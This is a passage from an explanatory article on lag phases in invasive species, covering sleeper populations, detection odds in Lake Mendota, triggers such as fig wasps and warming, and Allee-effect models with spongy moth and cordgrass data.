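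The calculation also assumes that somebody counts each whole sample. If half the samples go into storage, 200 tows are only as effective as 100, and the 46% in the table becomes 68%. Detection also depends on the season, because the animal is most abundant in autumn. Jake Walsh, who led the study of the outbreak, later calculated with two colleagues that doubling the effort in autumn improves detection as much as doubling it all year. The tows from spring and early summer therefore barely improved the chance of finding the animal.

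Walsh told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that finding the animal in the early years would have taken "hundreds or even thousands" of tows, but that three are likely to be enough once it is abundant. The formula gives similar numbers. For a 95% chance of at least one catch, the narrower net needs about 2,100 tows at one animal per 1,000 cubic metres, and about three tows at 0.7 animals per cubic metre.

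### How many populations are scarce and unseen?

Spear and colleagues argue that cases like this may be common. Most species have many small populations and only a few large ones, and they cite a 2013 comparison in which invasive aquatic species followed this pattern much as native ones did. If small populations are the most common and the hardest to find, maps of an invasive species must leave out many of the places where it lives.

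They apply the word "sleeper" to a single population, not a whole species. Other ecologists had used "sleeper species" for introduced species that are not yet widely invasive anywhere in a region. That label would have excluded the spiny water flea, which was already a notorious invader elsewhere while it was scarce in Lake Mendota.

Biologists sometimes know about a sleeper population before it spreads. For example, largemouth bass, bluegill and carp live in the shallow marinas of Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where the water is warm enough for them. Most of the lake is still too cold for these fish, but it is warming, and they could spread if it warms enough.

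Nobody knows how common sleeper populations are. The statistical argument makes it likely that many scarce populations have gone unrecorded, but a scarce population is a sleeper only if it could also become invasive, and only an outbreak proves that for certain. Finding an animal at low numbers does not prove that it belongs to a sleeper population either. In 2017 a single bloody red shrimp, the first recorded in Lake Superior, turned up in the harbour of Duluth and Superior. It could have been a stray or a member of a new or old population.

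### New finds that were not new arrivals

When people first find a species, they usually infer that it has just arrived, which can lead them to choose the wrong remedy. California officials repeatedly found small outbreaks of the medfly, a fruit pest. They treated each outbreak as a separate introduction, suppressed it until they could find no more flies, and concentrated on shipping restrictions meant to keep new flies out.

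The entomologist James Carey examined where and when the flies had appeared. According to Spear and colleagues, the pattern fitted a permanent, scarce population better than a series of new arrivals. If so, the emergency campaigns had reduced the flies below the level that searches could detect, without eliminating them, and import restrictions could not stop the next outbreak. The evidence is circumstantial, since repeated imports to the same districts could also produce clusters of detections. A permanent population and new imports may both have contributed, in which case the restrictions were useful but insufficient.

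The same problem affects campaigns that ask boaters to clean their boats to avoid spreading Eurasian watermilfoil, an invasive water plant, between lakes. Cleaning helps protect a lake that does not have the plant, but does much less for one where it is already growing unnoticed.

When the diatoms *Didymosphenia geminata* and *Stephanodiscus binderanus*, single-celled algae with silica shells, suddenly bloomed in Canadian waters, biologists thought they were newly introduced to North America. Shells in older layers of mud later showed that both species had been there at low numbers long before. A change in nutrients or climate probably caused the blooms, so tighter controls on imports would not have prevented them.

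Genetic evidence can change the date of an arrival too. The microbe *Phytophthora agathidicida* kills kauri, a large native tree of New Zealand. Sun and colleagues report that biologists thought it was a recent introduction until its family tree suggested that it had arrived before European settlement. They also describe the opposite error. An introduced form of the common reed, *Phragmites australis*, spread through North America, but people mistook it for the native reed because both belong to the same named species. More frequent surveys would not have helped, because observers could already see the plant but did not know it was foreign.

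### What improves the chance of detection

The simplest improvement is a wider net. A net one metre across filters four times as much water as a half-metre net. At a density of one animal per 1,000 cubic metres, this cuts the chance that 200 tows all miss the animal from 46% to about 4%. Since 2016 the North Temperate Lakes LTER, which monitors Lake Mendota, has used a half-metre net with a coarse mesh just for the spiny water flea. The programme's standard tows still catch the animal only occasionally.

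Searchers can also choose better places and times. In The Conversation, Walsh compares this to looking for blueberries in the produce section in late summer instead of searching the whole shop all year. He advises managers to search for each species separately if the species peak at different times or places. A manager with a dozen lakes may do better to search the few most vulnerable ones thoroughly than to spread the work evenly.

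This advice depends on knowing which lakes are vulnerable. Ecologists had considered Lake Mendota unsuitable for the spiny water flea, which prefers cold, unproductive lakes, because Mendota is warm and rich in nutrients. A manager who followed the best knowledge of the time would probably have put the extra effort into other lakes. Some untargeted sampling is therefore worth keeping, even though it is inefficient for any one species.

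Researchers can use archives to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the samples were collected. Museum specimens, for example, moved the first record of the sea squirt *Asterocarpa humilis* in Chile back by 103 years. Logs of an AI system's past conversations might serve the same purpose, though this is an inference from ecology. But an archive gives no early warning until somebody examines it. The October 2008 sample from Lake Mendota, taken before the outbreak, contained two spiny water fleas, but nobody counted it until afterwards. Walsh and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers process such samples as they collect them.

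A net samples one spot for a few minutes, whereas a slice of a sediment core contains what sank there over a much longer time. Cores work only for species that leave durable, recognisable remains, such as spines or silica shells, and the dates can be off by several years.

Environmental DNA, or eDNA, is the genetic material that organisms shed into their surroundings. Researchers can detect a species without catching it by filtering a water sample, extracting the DNA and comparing it with known sequences. Spear and colleagues report that eDNA surveys in a Chicago waterway detected Asian carp with less than one person-day of work. Crews who stunned fish with electric current and netted them needed 93 person-days to find one.

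That comparison comes from one group of fish in one waterway, and the advantage will differ between species. A positive result also shows only that DNA was in the water, and it may have come from a dead fish or from somewhere upstream. Identifying the species depends on reference databases, which Sun and colleagues describe as incomplete for many groups and regions. These limits make eDNA most useful for deciding where to survey with nets.

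### From discovery to the public record

Before a find appears in a database, someone has to identify the specimen, check the identification with a specialist and publish a report. The earliest 2009 sample from Lake Mendota that contained spiny water fleas was taken on 21 July, two months before the class trip that produced the first reported find. Most likely no one had counted the July sample by the time of the trip.

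Delays like this distort trends as well as dates. Suppose field workers find ten new species every year and publish a fifth of each year's finds in the same year and another fifth in each of the next four. The database will then contain all ten finds from four years ago but only two from the latest year. A plot of these numbers will appear to show invasions falling by 80% over four years, even though field workers found the same number of new species each year.

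Kelsey Brock, mentioned earlier in connection with the backlog of unreported species in Hawaii, began to suspect such an effect when a 2020 paper projected a slowdown in invasions of the Pacific Islands that did not match what she and her mentors saw in the field. According to The Wildlife Society, she and her collaborators found the same effect in models of several patterns of delay and in two Hawaiian datasets. Faster processing and a more complete search for records can correct some of the error. Brock also points to a shortage of taxonomists and the lack of a real-time database with steady funding.

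In 2026 Sun and colleagues proposed the term "dark invasions" for everything that separates the recorded state of invasions from the real risk. The term covers the detection and temporal uncertainty described earlier, along with four other kinds of uncertainty. Taxonomic uncertainty covers mistaken identity, as with the common reed. Biogeographic uncertainty concerns where a species is native, which is often impossible to establish for marine species that ships were moving before anyone mapped their ranges. Impact uncertainty arises because researchers have documented the ecological effects of only about 10% of non-native species. Regulatory uncertainty comes from laws that leave out real risks. Chinese law, for instance, defines invasive species as coming from outside the country, so it largely excludes fish that people move between Chinese river basins.

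These uncertainties can add to one another. People who misidentify a species will not record its spread, and without those records nobody will study its effects or regulate it. The proposal is a useful checklist of ways a reassuring list can be wrong, but it does not measure how wrong the list is. Sun and colleagues say that no single number can capture dark invasions.

They also argue that people should not treat a lack of evidence in databases and official lists as a sign of ecological safety. That is right for most databases, which rarely state how hard anyone searched. When the search effort is known, an empty record can provide some evidence of absence. The 200 empty tows in Lake Mendota were good evidence against a population of 50 million scattered animals, but almost none against a population of 50,000.

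## Can a change in the environment end a lag?

A change in the environment can end a lag, and for some plants the evidence is close to conclusive. The evidence is weaker in most cases, because an ecologist usually sees one outbreak, looks back for something that changed shortly before it, and has no similar site where nothing changed to compare it with. Spear and colleagues collected 21 examples and sorted them by the kind of trigger.

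| Kind of trigger | Examples | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| A changed food web | 4 | Cats on Macquarie Island after rabbits arrived |
| The arrival of a partner species | 7 | Fig trees in Florida and their wasps; pines in Argentina and their root fungi |
| A gradual change that crosses a threshold | 8 | Cordgrass on the island of Sylt; house mice on subantarctic islands |
| A chance event | 2 | St John's wort in Australia; the spiny water flea in Lake Mendota |

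These counts do not measure how common each kind of trigger is. The list leaves out places where, for example, rabbits arrived but cats stayed scarce, and two of the seven partner cases are models, not observed outbreaks.

In all four kinds, conditions change around the species. A lag can also end without such a change if the species reaches a better place. A plant that people first grew where the climate barely suits it may stay scarce until a few seeds land somewhere more favourable. Quarantine within a country could prevent that spread, but it would not stop a warming climate from ending a lag.

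### A missing partner arrives

A fig is a hollow cluster of flowers. With few exceptions, each species of fig tree depends on its own species of wasp for pollination, and the wasp can breed only in the figs of that tree species. Without the wasp, the tree can grow well but produces no fertile seed.

*Ficus microcarpa*, an Asian fig popular as a street tree, reached Florida before 1912, according to Florida Natural Areas Inventory's *Ficus microcarpa*. Riefner (2016) reports in *Ficus microcarpa (Moraceae) naturalized in Southern California, U. S. A* that it began to spread beyond the planted trees only after its pollinating wasp arrived by accident in the 1970s. Similarly, in Hawaii the tree produced no fertile seed until people released the wasp in the 1920s or 1930s to help with reforestation. In California the wasp turned up in 1994, and Riefner later found self-sown trees in five counties,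 many of them on bridges, walls and the trunks of palms.

The tree spread after the wasp arrived in three places, decades apart, so a coincidence with some local change in weather or land use is unlikely. People have introduced more than 60 exotic fig species to southern Florida, and Nadel, Frank and Knight report in *Escapees and Accomplices* that three became weeds because immigrant wasps pollinate them. Together, these findings are the best evidence for any of the four kinds of trigger because they include a known mechanism, repeated cases and a comparison group.

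The figs do not fit the definition of a sleeper population well, because planted trees that produce no fertile seed are not a self-sustaining population. Their delay came before establishment. The tree also needs more than the wasp, since frost limits where it can grow and birds and other animals have to carry its seeds.

### A changed food web

People discovered Macquarie Island, south-west of New Zealand, in 1810, and by 1820 it had wild cats. The island's own species of ground-nesting parakeet was still numerous in 1880. People released rabbits there in 1879. The last definite sighting of the parakeet was in early 1890.

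Taylor (1979), in *How the Macquarie Island Parakeet Became Extinct*, attributes this timing to the cats' winter food supply. Millions of seabirds bred on the island in summer, but few stayed for the winter, and there were no other small mammals, so hunger would have kept the number of cats low. Within two years the rabbits were swarming at the northern end of the island, giving the cats food all year round. More cats could then survive the winter, and they kept killing parakeets as well as rabbits. A visitor in 1894 found the cats "very numerous and of great size".

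The rabbits probably did increase the number of cats. Both animals had become rare again by about 1909, as expected if this explanation is right. It is less certain that the cats alone drove the parakeet to extinction. Wekas, flightless birds from New Zealand that eat eggs and chicks, also multiplied in the 1880s, and Taylor thinks they contributed. In the 1870s, sealers, who had killed and eaten parakeets in earlier years, began to work on the island every year. The number of cats is inferred from visitors' remarks and may be too low for the years before 1879, because sealers seldom went inland, where the cats lived.

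In the other three food-web cases, the trigger was the removal of an animal. Fennel spread on Santa Cruz Island after the livestock left, a vine covered parts of Sarigan Island in the Pacific after people removed goats and pigs, and crazy ants multiplied on Bird Island in the Seychelles after people eradicated rats. A removal has a known date, and people presumably chose it for reasons unrelated to the ants or the vine, so a coincidence is somewhat less likely than on Macquarie. Work to repair an island can therefore release another invader.

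The trigger can be in place before the invader arrives. Taylor warned that mice on Antipodes Island, which has two parakeet species, looked fairly harmless but would feed cats through the winter if cats ever reached the island.

### A gradual change crosses a threshold

In 1927, people introduced common cordgrass (*Spartina anglica*), a salt-marsh grass, to the Wadden Sea, on the south-eastern edge of the North Sea. It spread vigorously along the mainland but slowly on the German island of Sylt, near the grass's northern limit in Europe. After 1985 it colonised many new sites on Sylt and formed dense stands. Ecologists had expected it to hold steady or decline, because rising seas and more frequent storms were narrowing the zone where it could grow.

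Reise, Loebl and van Beusekom (2006), in *Is spread of the neophyte Spartina anglica recently enhanced by increasing temperatures?*, link the grass's spread to warmer springs. The grass needs at least 4°C to germinate and 7°C to photosynthesize. From about 1987, January to April became warmer, and spring temperatures passed both thresholds more often.

A small rise in the average temperature can greatly increase the number of days above a threshold. Suppose that daily temperatures in early spring follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. About 31% of days are then warm enough for germination (above 4°C), and about 2% are warm enough for photosynthesis (above 7°C). If the mean rises by 1.5°C, the first share nearly doubles to 60% and the second more than quadruples to 11%. These figures are invented, but the same effect could make slow warming look like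 a sudden trigger.

Reise and colleagues only suggest that warmth promoted the spread. The thresholds provide a mechanism, but the field evidence is that two things changed at about the same time on one island. Some of the growth may have come before the warming, since Reise and colleagues date the spread to after 1985 and the warming to about 1987. The length of the lag is also unclear. Spear and colleagues say growth sped up about 15 years after the plant was introduced, which can be right only if it reached Sylt around 1970.

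Spear and colleagues also list the Pacific oyster, a barnacle and a slipper limpet, which multiplied on Sylt as the climate warmed. Seeing four such different species multiply makes it more plausible that temperature matters, but all four were also exposed to any other changes on that coast. Buschbaum, van Beusekom and colleagues suggest that warming is most likely to end a lag in species from regions warmer than the one they have entered.

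### A chance event

St John's wort, a European herb that is toxic to livestock, persisted at low numbers in south-eastern Australia, with a store of seeds in the soil. According to Spear and colleagues, the plant became abundant after exceptionally heavy rain allowed the seeds to germinate. Seeds from many years can sprout together after such rain, so the outbreak can be much larger than expected from the number of living plants. The rain released a store of seeds that already existed, whereas the unusual year in Lake Mendota built up a store of eggs.

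If rain caused the outbreak, watered plots should produce more seedlings than dry ones, and later wet years should bring more outbreaks. Both predictions would be fairly easy to test, but Spear and colleagues cite neither comparison. As they describe it, the evidence is one wet spell followed by one outbreak. The Lake Mendota case is better supported because it has a population model, despite that model's weaknesses.

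An outbreak can also have more than one kind of trigger. On Santa Cruz, the departure of the livestock and the end of the drought may both have triggered the fennel outbreak.

### The species reaches a better climate

Robeck and colleagues used their herbarium data to look for plants that had escaped a lag by moving. They kept plants with at least 15 specimens from the lag and 15 from the expansion, and dropped lags shorter than five years. This left 553 pairs of a species and a region, so a plant with lags in two regions counts twice.

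For each specimen, they looked up eight climate variables at the place of collection, such as annual mean temperature and rainfall in the driest quarter. Each specimen is then a point in an eight-dimensional space. Specimens from the lag form one cloud of points, and later specimens form another. The centroid of each cloud is the average climate where people collected the plant in that period.

They measured the gap between the two centroids with the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses a difference relative to the scatter in the data:

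*D* = √[(**a** − **b**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**a** − **b**)]

- **a** and **b** are the centroids of the lag and the expansion, each a list of eight averages.
- **S** is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how closely the variables move together.

With a single variable, *D* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the average temperature of a plant's sites falls from 15°C to 13°C. *D* is 1 if the standard deviation across sites is 2°C, but only 0.25 if it is 8°C. With several variables, the formula also accounts for correlations between them. Places with cold winters usually have a low annual mean temperature too, so a move to colder places is not counted twice.

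Two random samples of specimens from the same plant will have slightly different centroids. To allow for this, Robeck and colleagues pooled each plant's specimens from both periods, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and measured the distance between centroids again. They did this 1,000 times for each plant and called the real shift significant if it reached the top 5% of the shuffled distances. Of the 553 plants, 446 (81%) had significant shifts, compared with about 28 expected by chance.

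They also drew an ellipsoid, an egg-shaped boundary in the climate space, just large enough to contain every specimen from the lag. On average, 44% of the later specimens lay outside it. In most regions the later specimens came from colder places.

The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 98%, for species whose climates differed between the two periods. This figure counts a species if its centroid shifted or if its two climate ranges did not fully overlap. The second criterion is very easy to meet when there are many later specimens. If each has a 1% chance of falling outside the earlier range, the chance that at least one of 500 will is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The 81% figure is better because it comes from a statistical test.

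Two plants in Australia show the range of results. The star-thistle *Centaurea calcitrapa* grew in clearly different climates after its lag than during it. The grass *Chloris virgata* also had a lag and then an expansion, but it grew in much the same climates during both. If its lag was real, something other than a change in climate must have ended it.

### Would ordinary spread look the same?

Any plant that spreads outwards from a port will meet new climates, whatever made it start to spread. The shuffling test does not account for this. It checks whether the early and late specimens could be random draws from the same set of places, and it will usually reject that possibility for a plant that has expanded its range.

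Robeck and colleagues examined 1,849 species without a lag. They cut each record at a random date, as if a lag had ended there, and measured the distance between the earlier and later climates. The distances were significantly smaller than for the plants with real lags. They concluded that neither chance nor sampling could explain the climate shifts, although in their abstract they write more cautiously that sampling problems remain possible.

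The caution is justified, because a small sample alone increases the distance. If two groups come from the same climates and the later group is very large, sampling error gives an average *D*² of about 8/*n*, where 8 is the number of variables and *n* is the number of early specimens. *D* is then about 0.7 for 15 early specimens and 0.2 for 150. Lag phases supplied only about 4% of the specimens in this analysis, whereas a random cut will often leave far more in the early group. Robeck and colleagues do not mention matching the group sizes in this comparison. They did find that the distance shrank as the number of lag specimens grew.

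Sparse early sampling affects the 44% even more, because 15 specimens are too few to outline a climate range in eight dimensions. If the climate values follow a normal distribution, roughly 70% of new specimens from exactly the same climates would fall outside a boundary drawn around 15 early specimens, compared with about 3% for a boundary drawn around 100. The average of 44% must therefore include some apparent novelty caused only by sparse early sampling.

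Robeck and colleagues also compared each plant's spread into new climates with its spread into new areas. In the United States, Britain and Australia, plants with more of their later specimens outside the old geographical range tended to have fewer in new climates. Simple outward spread should produce the opposite pattern. But the boundary of the old climates includes every early specimen, while the boundary of the old geographical range leaves out the most isolated quarter or so. A few distant early specimens could therefore make the later climates look less new and the later locations look newer.

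The results also vary by region. The same three countries supplied 85% of the plants, and 85% of those plants had a significant shift. The figure was 53% across the other regions and 22% in South Africa (6 of 27 plants).

All the climate data are averages for 1950 to 2000, so specimens collected on the same hillside in 1890 and 2010 get the same temperature. Robeck and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that a shift could come only from plants growing in different places. As a result, the analysis cannot detect a lag that ended because the hillside grew warmer. If warming let a plant spread to high ground that had been too cold, the analysis would wrongly show a move into a colder climate.

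The method also cannot show that a plant reached a new climate first and multiplied as a result. The boundary contains every specimen from the lag, so any specimen outside it must date from after the lag. A plant that multiplied for another reason, such as a new pollinator, and then spread into new climates would leave the same pattern. The 81% is good evidence that most of these plants grew in different climates after the lag, but only weak evidence that the new climates ended it.

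*Effective ecology*, a post about the research behind the study, recommends simulating "virtual species" to find out how patterns like the lag phase arise. A researcher could simulate plants that do equally well in every climate, let them spread from a port after a delay, and sample them as sparsely as the early botanists did. If most of these plants also showed a significant shift, the 81% could be explained without climate.

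## How do Allee effects hold a small population back?

Florida's figs produced no fertile seed because they lacked a wasp. A plant can also fail to set seed because too few of its own species grow nearby, which keeps the population small. This is an Allee effect, in which growth per individual is lower when a population is small or sparse. It is named after the Chicago ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who identified it in 1931.

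Allee effects can be weak or strong. Under a weak effect, a small population grows slowly, which can produce a very long lag even if the environment doesn't change. Under a strong effect, a population below a certain threshold shrinks and should eventually go extinct, so something else must explain a lag in which a species survived below the threshold and later spread.

### Why scarcity can slow growth

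The most familiar cause is difficulty finding a mate. *Ecological and Evolutionary Consequences of Allee Effects in Small Founder Populations* (Kanarek, 2011) describes several cases. Chinese mitten crabs have to find each other by physical contact. Zebra mussels shed eggs and sperm into the water, where they become too dilute for fertilization if the adults live far apart. In some parasitic insects used for pest control, females that do not mate produce only sons, so a sparse generation leaves too few females for the next one.

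Being in a large group can also protect animals from predators. Suppose the mice in a wood can eat 200 caterpillars in a season. They could eat every caterpillar in a group of 150, but only 2% of a group of 10,000.

A disadvantage of this kind does not always slow the population's growth. Ecologists call it a component Allee effect if it lowers one part of an individual's success, such as mating, and a demographic Allee effect if it lowers the population's overall growth rate. Scarce animals may find fewer mates but more food, and the two effects can cancel out. A single fertilised mitten crab has so many young that she may be able to sustain a population.

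The spiny water flea may be another case. Kanarek cites a 2011 study in which the animals were less likely to mate at low density, enough to make establishment much less likely. Since mating produces the resting eggs, both scarcity and summer heat may have limited the egg bank in Lake Mendota, although this is only an inference from the two studies.

### How a weak effect produces a long lag

Suppose that a population of *N* individuals has a yearly growth rate per individual of

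0.3*N* / (*N* + 500)

This is about 0.6% when there are 10 individuals and 15% when there are 500, and it approaches 30% in a very large population. It is never negative, so the effect is weak. The whole population grows at *dN*/*dt* = 0.3*N*² / (*N* + 500). To find how long it takes to go from 10 to 500, rearrange this and integrate:

*t* = ∫₁₀⁵⁰⁰ (*N* + 500) / (0.3*N*²) *dN*

= (1/0.3) × [ln *N* − 500/*N*]₁₀⁵⁰⁰

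= (1/0.3) × [ln 50 + 500 × (1/10 − 1/500)]

= (3.9 + 49) / 0.3 ≈ 176 years

At a constant growth rate of 0.3, the second term disappears and the answer is ln 50 / 0.3 ≈ 13 years. Nearly all of the extra time comes at the start:

| Growth in numbers | Years with the weak effect | Years at a constant 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 85.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 to 50 | 53.1 | 3.1 |
| 50 to 100 | 19.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 to 500 | 18.7 | 5.4 |
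| Total | 176.4 | 13.0 |

The lag therefore depends heavily on how many individuals arrive. If 20 arrive instead of 10, it is only about half as long.

This kind of lag does not fit clearly into either of Crooks and Soulé's categories, inherent and prolonged. They listed the Allee effect among the environmental causes of prolonged lags, but Hawks suggests that it could count as inherent because the growth rate depends on density from the beginning. Unlike in ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate changes, but it can do so without any change in the species or its environment.

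The formula also leaves out chance. If individuals live for five years on average and births and deaths happen at random, only about 40% of populations that start with 10 individuals survive. An ecologist who finds a population after it has spread is looking at one of the survivors. These tend to have had a lucky run of early births, so they usually get through the slow stage sooner than the formula predicts.

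### Why a strong effect predicts extinction

The standard equation for a strong Allee effect is

*dN*/*dt* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)(*N*/*A* − 1)

- *N* is the size or density of the population, and *dN*/*dt* is its rate of change over time *t*.
- *r* is a positive constant that sets the pace. When *N* is close to zero, the population shrinks at the rate *r*.
- *K* is the carrying capacity, the level above which crowding makes the population shrink.
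- *A* is the Allee threshold, which lies between 0 and *K*.

The last bracket is negative when *N* is below *A*, so the population shrinks towards zero. Between *A* and *K* both brackets are positive, so the population grows towards *K*. At exactly *A* the population stays constant, but any small disturbance sends it up or down.

With *r* = 0.1 a year, *A* = 50 and *K* = 1,000, the outcome depends on the starting number:

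| Starting number | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 25 | Falls to 1 after 39 years |
| 49 | Falls to 1 after 80 years |
| 51 | Reaches 100 after 34 years and 500 after 42 |
| 60 | Reaches 100 after 12 years and 500 after 19 |

The population that starts at 51 goes through a lag only because it started just above the threshold. A population of 25 could look much the same to a surveyor for its first few decades, since it is also scarce and harmless, but it is dying out. To explain a lag in a population that starts below *A*, an ecologist has to explain how it crossed the threshold.

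### How a population can cross the threshold

New arrivals are the simplest explanation. In the example above, a population below the threshold never loses more than about 1.2 individuals a year. A population that starts from zero and gains one newcomer a year rises to about 14 and stays there. With two newcomers a year, it reaches 100 after about 57 years and 500 only seven years later. With steady immigration, a strong Allee effect can therefore produce a long lag, and a small increase in arrivals can determine whether the lag ever ends.

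In his simulations, Kanarek found that further immigration rescued small founding populations more effectively than evolution did.

Chance can also carry a population over the threshold, through a run of successful matings or a good season. In *Establishing a beachhead*, a model of local populations linked by migration gives populations below the threshold a positive probability of success. *Allee effects, aggregation, and invasion success* (Kanarek, Webb and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2005 review by Caz Taylor and Alan Hastings for the general result that randomness tends to help populations that start below the threshold. Randomness may also harm populations that start just above the threshold, since a few bad years can push them below it.

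The equation assumes that all individuals are equally likely to meet, but an animal's chance of finding a mate depends on how many others are nearby. Ten moths may breed successfully in one orchard but not if they are scattered across a county. Kanarek and colleagues simulated individuals whose births and deaths depended on the number of neighbours. Small groups of founders could establish themselves if they were clumped and dispersed slowly enough to stay together, but slow dispersal also slowed their later spread.

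In *Allee dynamics and the spread of invading organisms* (1993), Mark Lewis and Peter Kareiva added random movement to a growth equation of this kind to examine the effect of space. In their model, as *Allee effects induce critical area for establishment in gypsy moth invasion* explains, a population must exceed a critical area as well as a critical density. A small patch loses a higher proportion of its members across its edge than a large one, so its density falls and it can collapse even if it started above *A*.

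Once a patch is large enough, its edge moves outwards. For a straight front, the model gives a constant speed of

*v* = √(*rDK* / 2*A*) × (1 − 2*A*/*K*)

where *D* measures how quickly individuals disperse. The front advances if *A* is less than half of *K*, stops if it is exactly half, and retreats if it is more. A patch just above the critical area expands very slowly at first, which could look like a lag, but a front that is already moving gives steady spread.

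Allee effects can also slow an invasion by making long-distance dispersal fail. Without Allee effects, a few individuals that travel far ahead of the front can found new colonies and accelerate the spread. *The spread of non-native species* points out that such colonies are usually sparse, so a strong Allee effect can wipe them out even where the habitat is good.

### Spongy moths in North America

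The best field measurements of a threshold come from the spongy moth, *Lymantria dispar* (the gypsy moth in older papers), whose caterpillars strip the leaves from trees. It escaped near Boston in 1869. Females in North America cannot fly, and males find them by following a scent, or pheromone. Each year the US Department of Agriculture sets out 130,000 to 150,000 pheromone traps, mostly about 2 kilometres apart, along the edge of the moth's range.

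In *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation in the strength of Allee effects*, Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007) used the catches from 1996 to 2004 to estimate the number of male moths per trap in cells of 5 by 5 kilometres. They then compared each cell's estimate with the next year's, leaving out cells that started at zero and those close to places treated to control the moths. This gave more than 65,000 pairs of estimates.

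They defined the threshold as the lowest density at which a population had an even chance of at least replacing itself the next year. They preferred this to estimating the growth rate directly, because when there are only one or two moths, a small counting error greatly changes the estimate.

| Region | Pairs | Threshold, moths per trap |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 29,822 | 2.2 |
| West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina | 20,339 | 20.7 |
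| Ohio, Indiana and Illinois | 15,315 | None found |

In the third region, populations were more likely to shrink than grow at every density, perhaps because the moth's preferred trees are less common there. The threshold also changed from year to year. In Wisconsin from 2002 to 2003, even very small populations replaced themselves at very high rates. Tobin and colleagues did not know why the threshold varied, since finding a mate seems to be similarly difficult everywhere.

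Within each region, the moth spread more slowly in years when the Allee effect was stronger, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.95. These figures probably overstate the causal link, because Tobin and colleagues used the same trap data to measure both the Allee effect and the speed of spread. They measured speed by tracking how far lines of equal moth density moved. If sparse populations shrink in a given year, the measured Allee effect gets stronger and the lines tend to retreat, so the two measurements partly reflect the same change.

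In *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth*, Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues found a similar threshold, about 17 moths per trap, using trap data from Virginia and West Virginia. Both studies used data from the same programme, so this is not independent confirmation. Johnson and colleagues also examined which counties came under quarantine for the moth each year from 1960 to 2002, and found that the invasion advanced in pulses about four years apart.

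One explanation for the moths' pulsed spread combines the threshold with accidental transport by people. A vehicle may carry moths far beyond the front, but the new colony fails unless enough moths arrive. The front therefore pauses until the populations just behind it are dense enough to supply them. A simulation with both features produced pulses every four years, while versions missing either one did not.

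These studies are good evidence that sparse spongy moth populations tend to die out, and fairly good evidence that this can interrupt an invasion. But the interruptions last a few years and come after the species has established itself over a huge area. The studies are not evidence that an Allee effect held the moth back for decades after 1869, or that Allee effects do so in other species.

### Cordgrass in Willapa Bay

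Smooth cordgrass, *Spartina alterniflora*, is a better example of a long lag. By 2004, this Atlantic relative of the cordgrass on Sylt had been in Willapa Bay, Washington State, for about a century but covered only about a quarter of the bay. Heather Davis and colleagues compared pollination in isolated plants with pollination in plants that had merged into a meadow. According to UC Davis' *Pollination Find Could Lead to Cordgrass Control*, the isolated plants received little pollen and made very few seeds. Kanarek puts the difference in seed production at a factor of eight.

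Davis thought this explained why the grass had covered so little of the bay. The effect on the whole invasion seems to have been smaller than the effect on seeds. Taylor, Davis and colleagues (2004), in *Consequences of an Allee Effect in the Invasion of a Pacific Estuary*, built the pollen shortage into two models and found a weak Allee effect. The grass spread at about 19% with the effect and 31% without it. If these are yearly increases in area, a thousandfold expansion takes about 40 years with the effect and 26 without it. The 14-year delay is substantial, but it is only about a third of the total time.

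One reason for the modest effect may be that the plant does not spread only by seed. Taylor and Hastings (2005), in their work on controlling the grass, write that sparse plants produce fewer seeds but grow outwards faster.

Buhle, Feist and Hilborn (2012), in *Population dynamics and control of invasive Spartina alterniflora*, looked for the Allee effect in records of the invasion over time. They found none, whether they measured scarcity by the total area invaded or by the average distance between neighbouring clones (patches that each grew from a single plant). They found strong evidence that each plant produced more seedlings in warmer years. Finding no Allee effect weakens the case that pollen shortage caused the long delay, but it does not contradict the pollination study, because a plant can produce far fewer seeds without a detectable change in population growth.

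### Pushing a population below its threshold

A strong Allee effect makes eradication easier because a control team may only need to push the population below the threshold. Without the effect, a few survivors can rebuild the population, so the team has to find every individual. Liebhold and Tobin (2008) recommend either pushing the population below the threshold or strengthening the Allee effect, so that the population dies out without further work. In spongy moths, for example, a team could strengthen the effect by spreading artificial pheromone so that males have trouble finding females.

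In the worked example with a threshold of 50, a team that reduces a population from 400 to 48 has in theory done enough for it to die out. But those 48 would take about 72 years to dwindle to one, compared with 25 years if the team had left only 10. During those 72 years, a good season could lift the population back over the threshold.

New arrivals are a greater problem. With one newcomer a year, the threshold in the example falls from 50 to about 35, so the 48 survivors would recover. Even if the team left only 10, the population would settle at about 14 instead of dying out. So the team would also have to stop the arrivals or keep returning.

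It also matters how close together the survivors are, since 48 plants scattered across a valley may be too sparse to breed but may do well in one clump. The threshold can also differ between habitats. *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* puts the minimum for common ragweed at about 5 plants on river banks and 10 to 16 in other habitats outside grassland. Thresholds can also vary from year to year, as the spongy moth's does, so a team should aim well below its best estimate of the threshold.

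Johnson and colleagues recommend suppressing dense spongy moth populations just behind the invasion front as well as eradicating new colonies ahead of it. Suppression would reduce the number of moths reaching new colonies, so more colonies would start below the Allee threshold and die out.

Early action can be worthwhile even without an Allee effect. Buhle and colleagues simulated the Willapa Bay invasion and found that the chance of eradication within 10 years jumped from about 0% to about 100% at a critical level of yearly removal effort. That level was 95% lower if removal started early. For the same effort, removing the smallest clones first worked better than removing the largest first or choosing at random.

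## Can genetic adaptation turn a harmless species into an invader?

In the cases described so far, a lag ended because the surroundings changed or the population passed a threshold. A lag may also end through genetic adaptation, as natural selection makes gene variants suited to the new place more common. Introduced species adapt quickly, and hybridisation has produced at least one major invader. But there is much less evidence that adaptation has ended a lag, because researchers have rarely tracked both a population's genes and its growth from the quiet period into the expansion.

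### Where useful variation comes from

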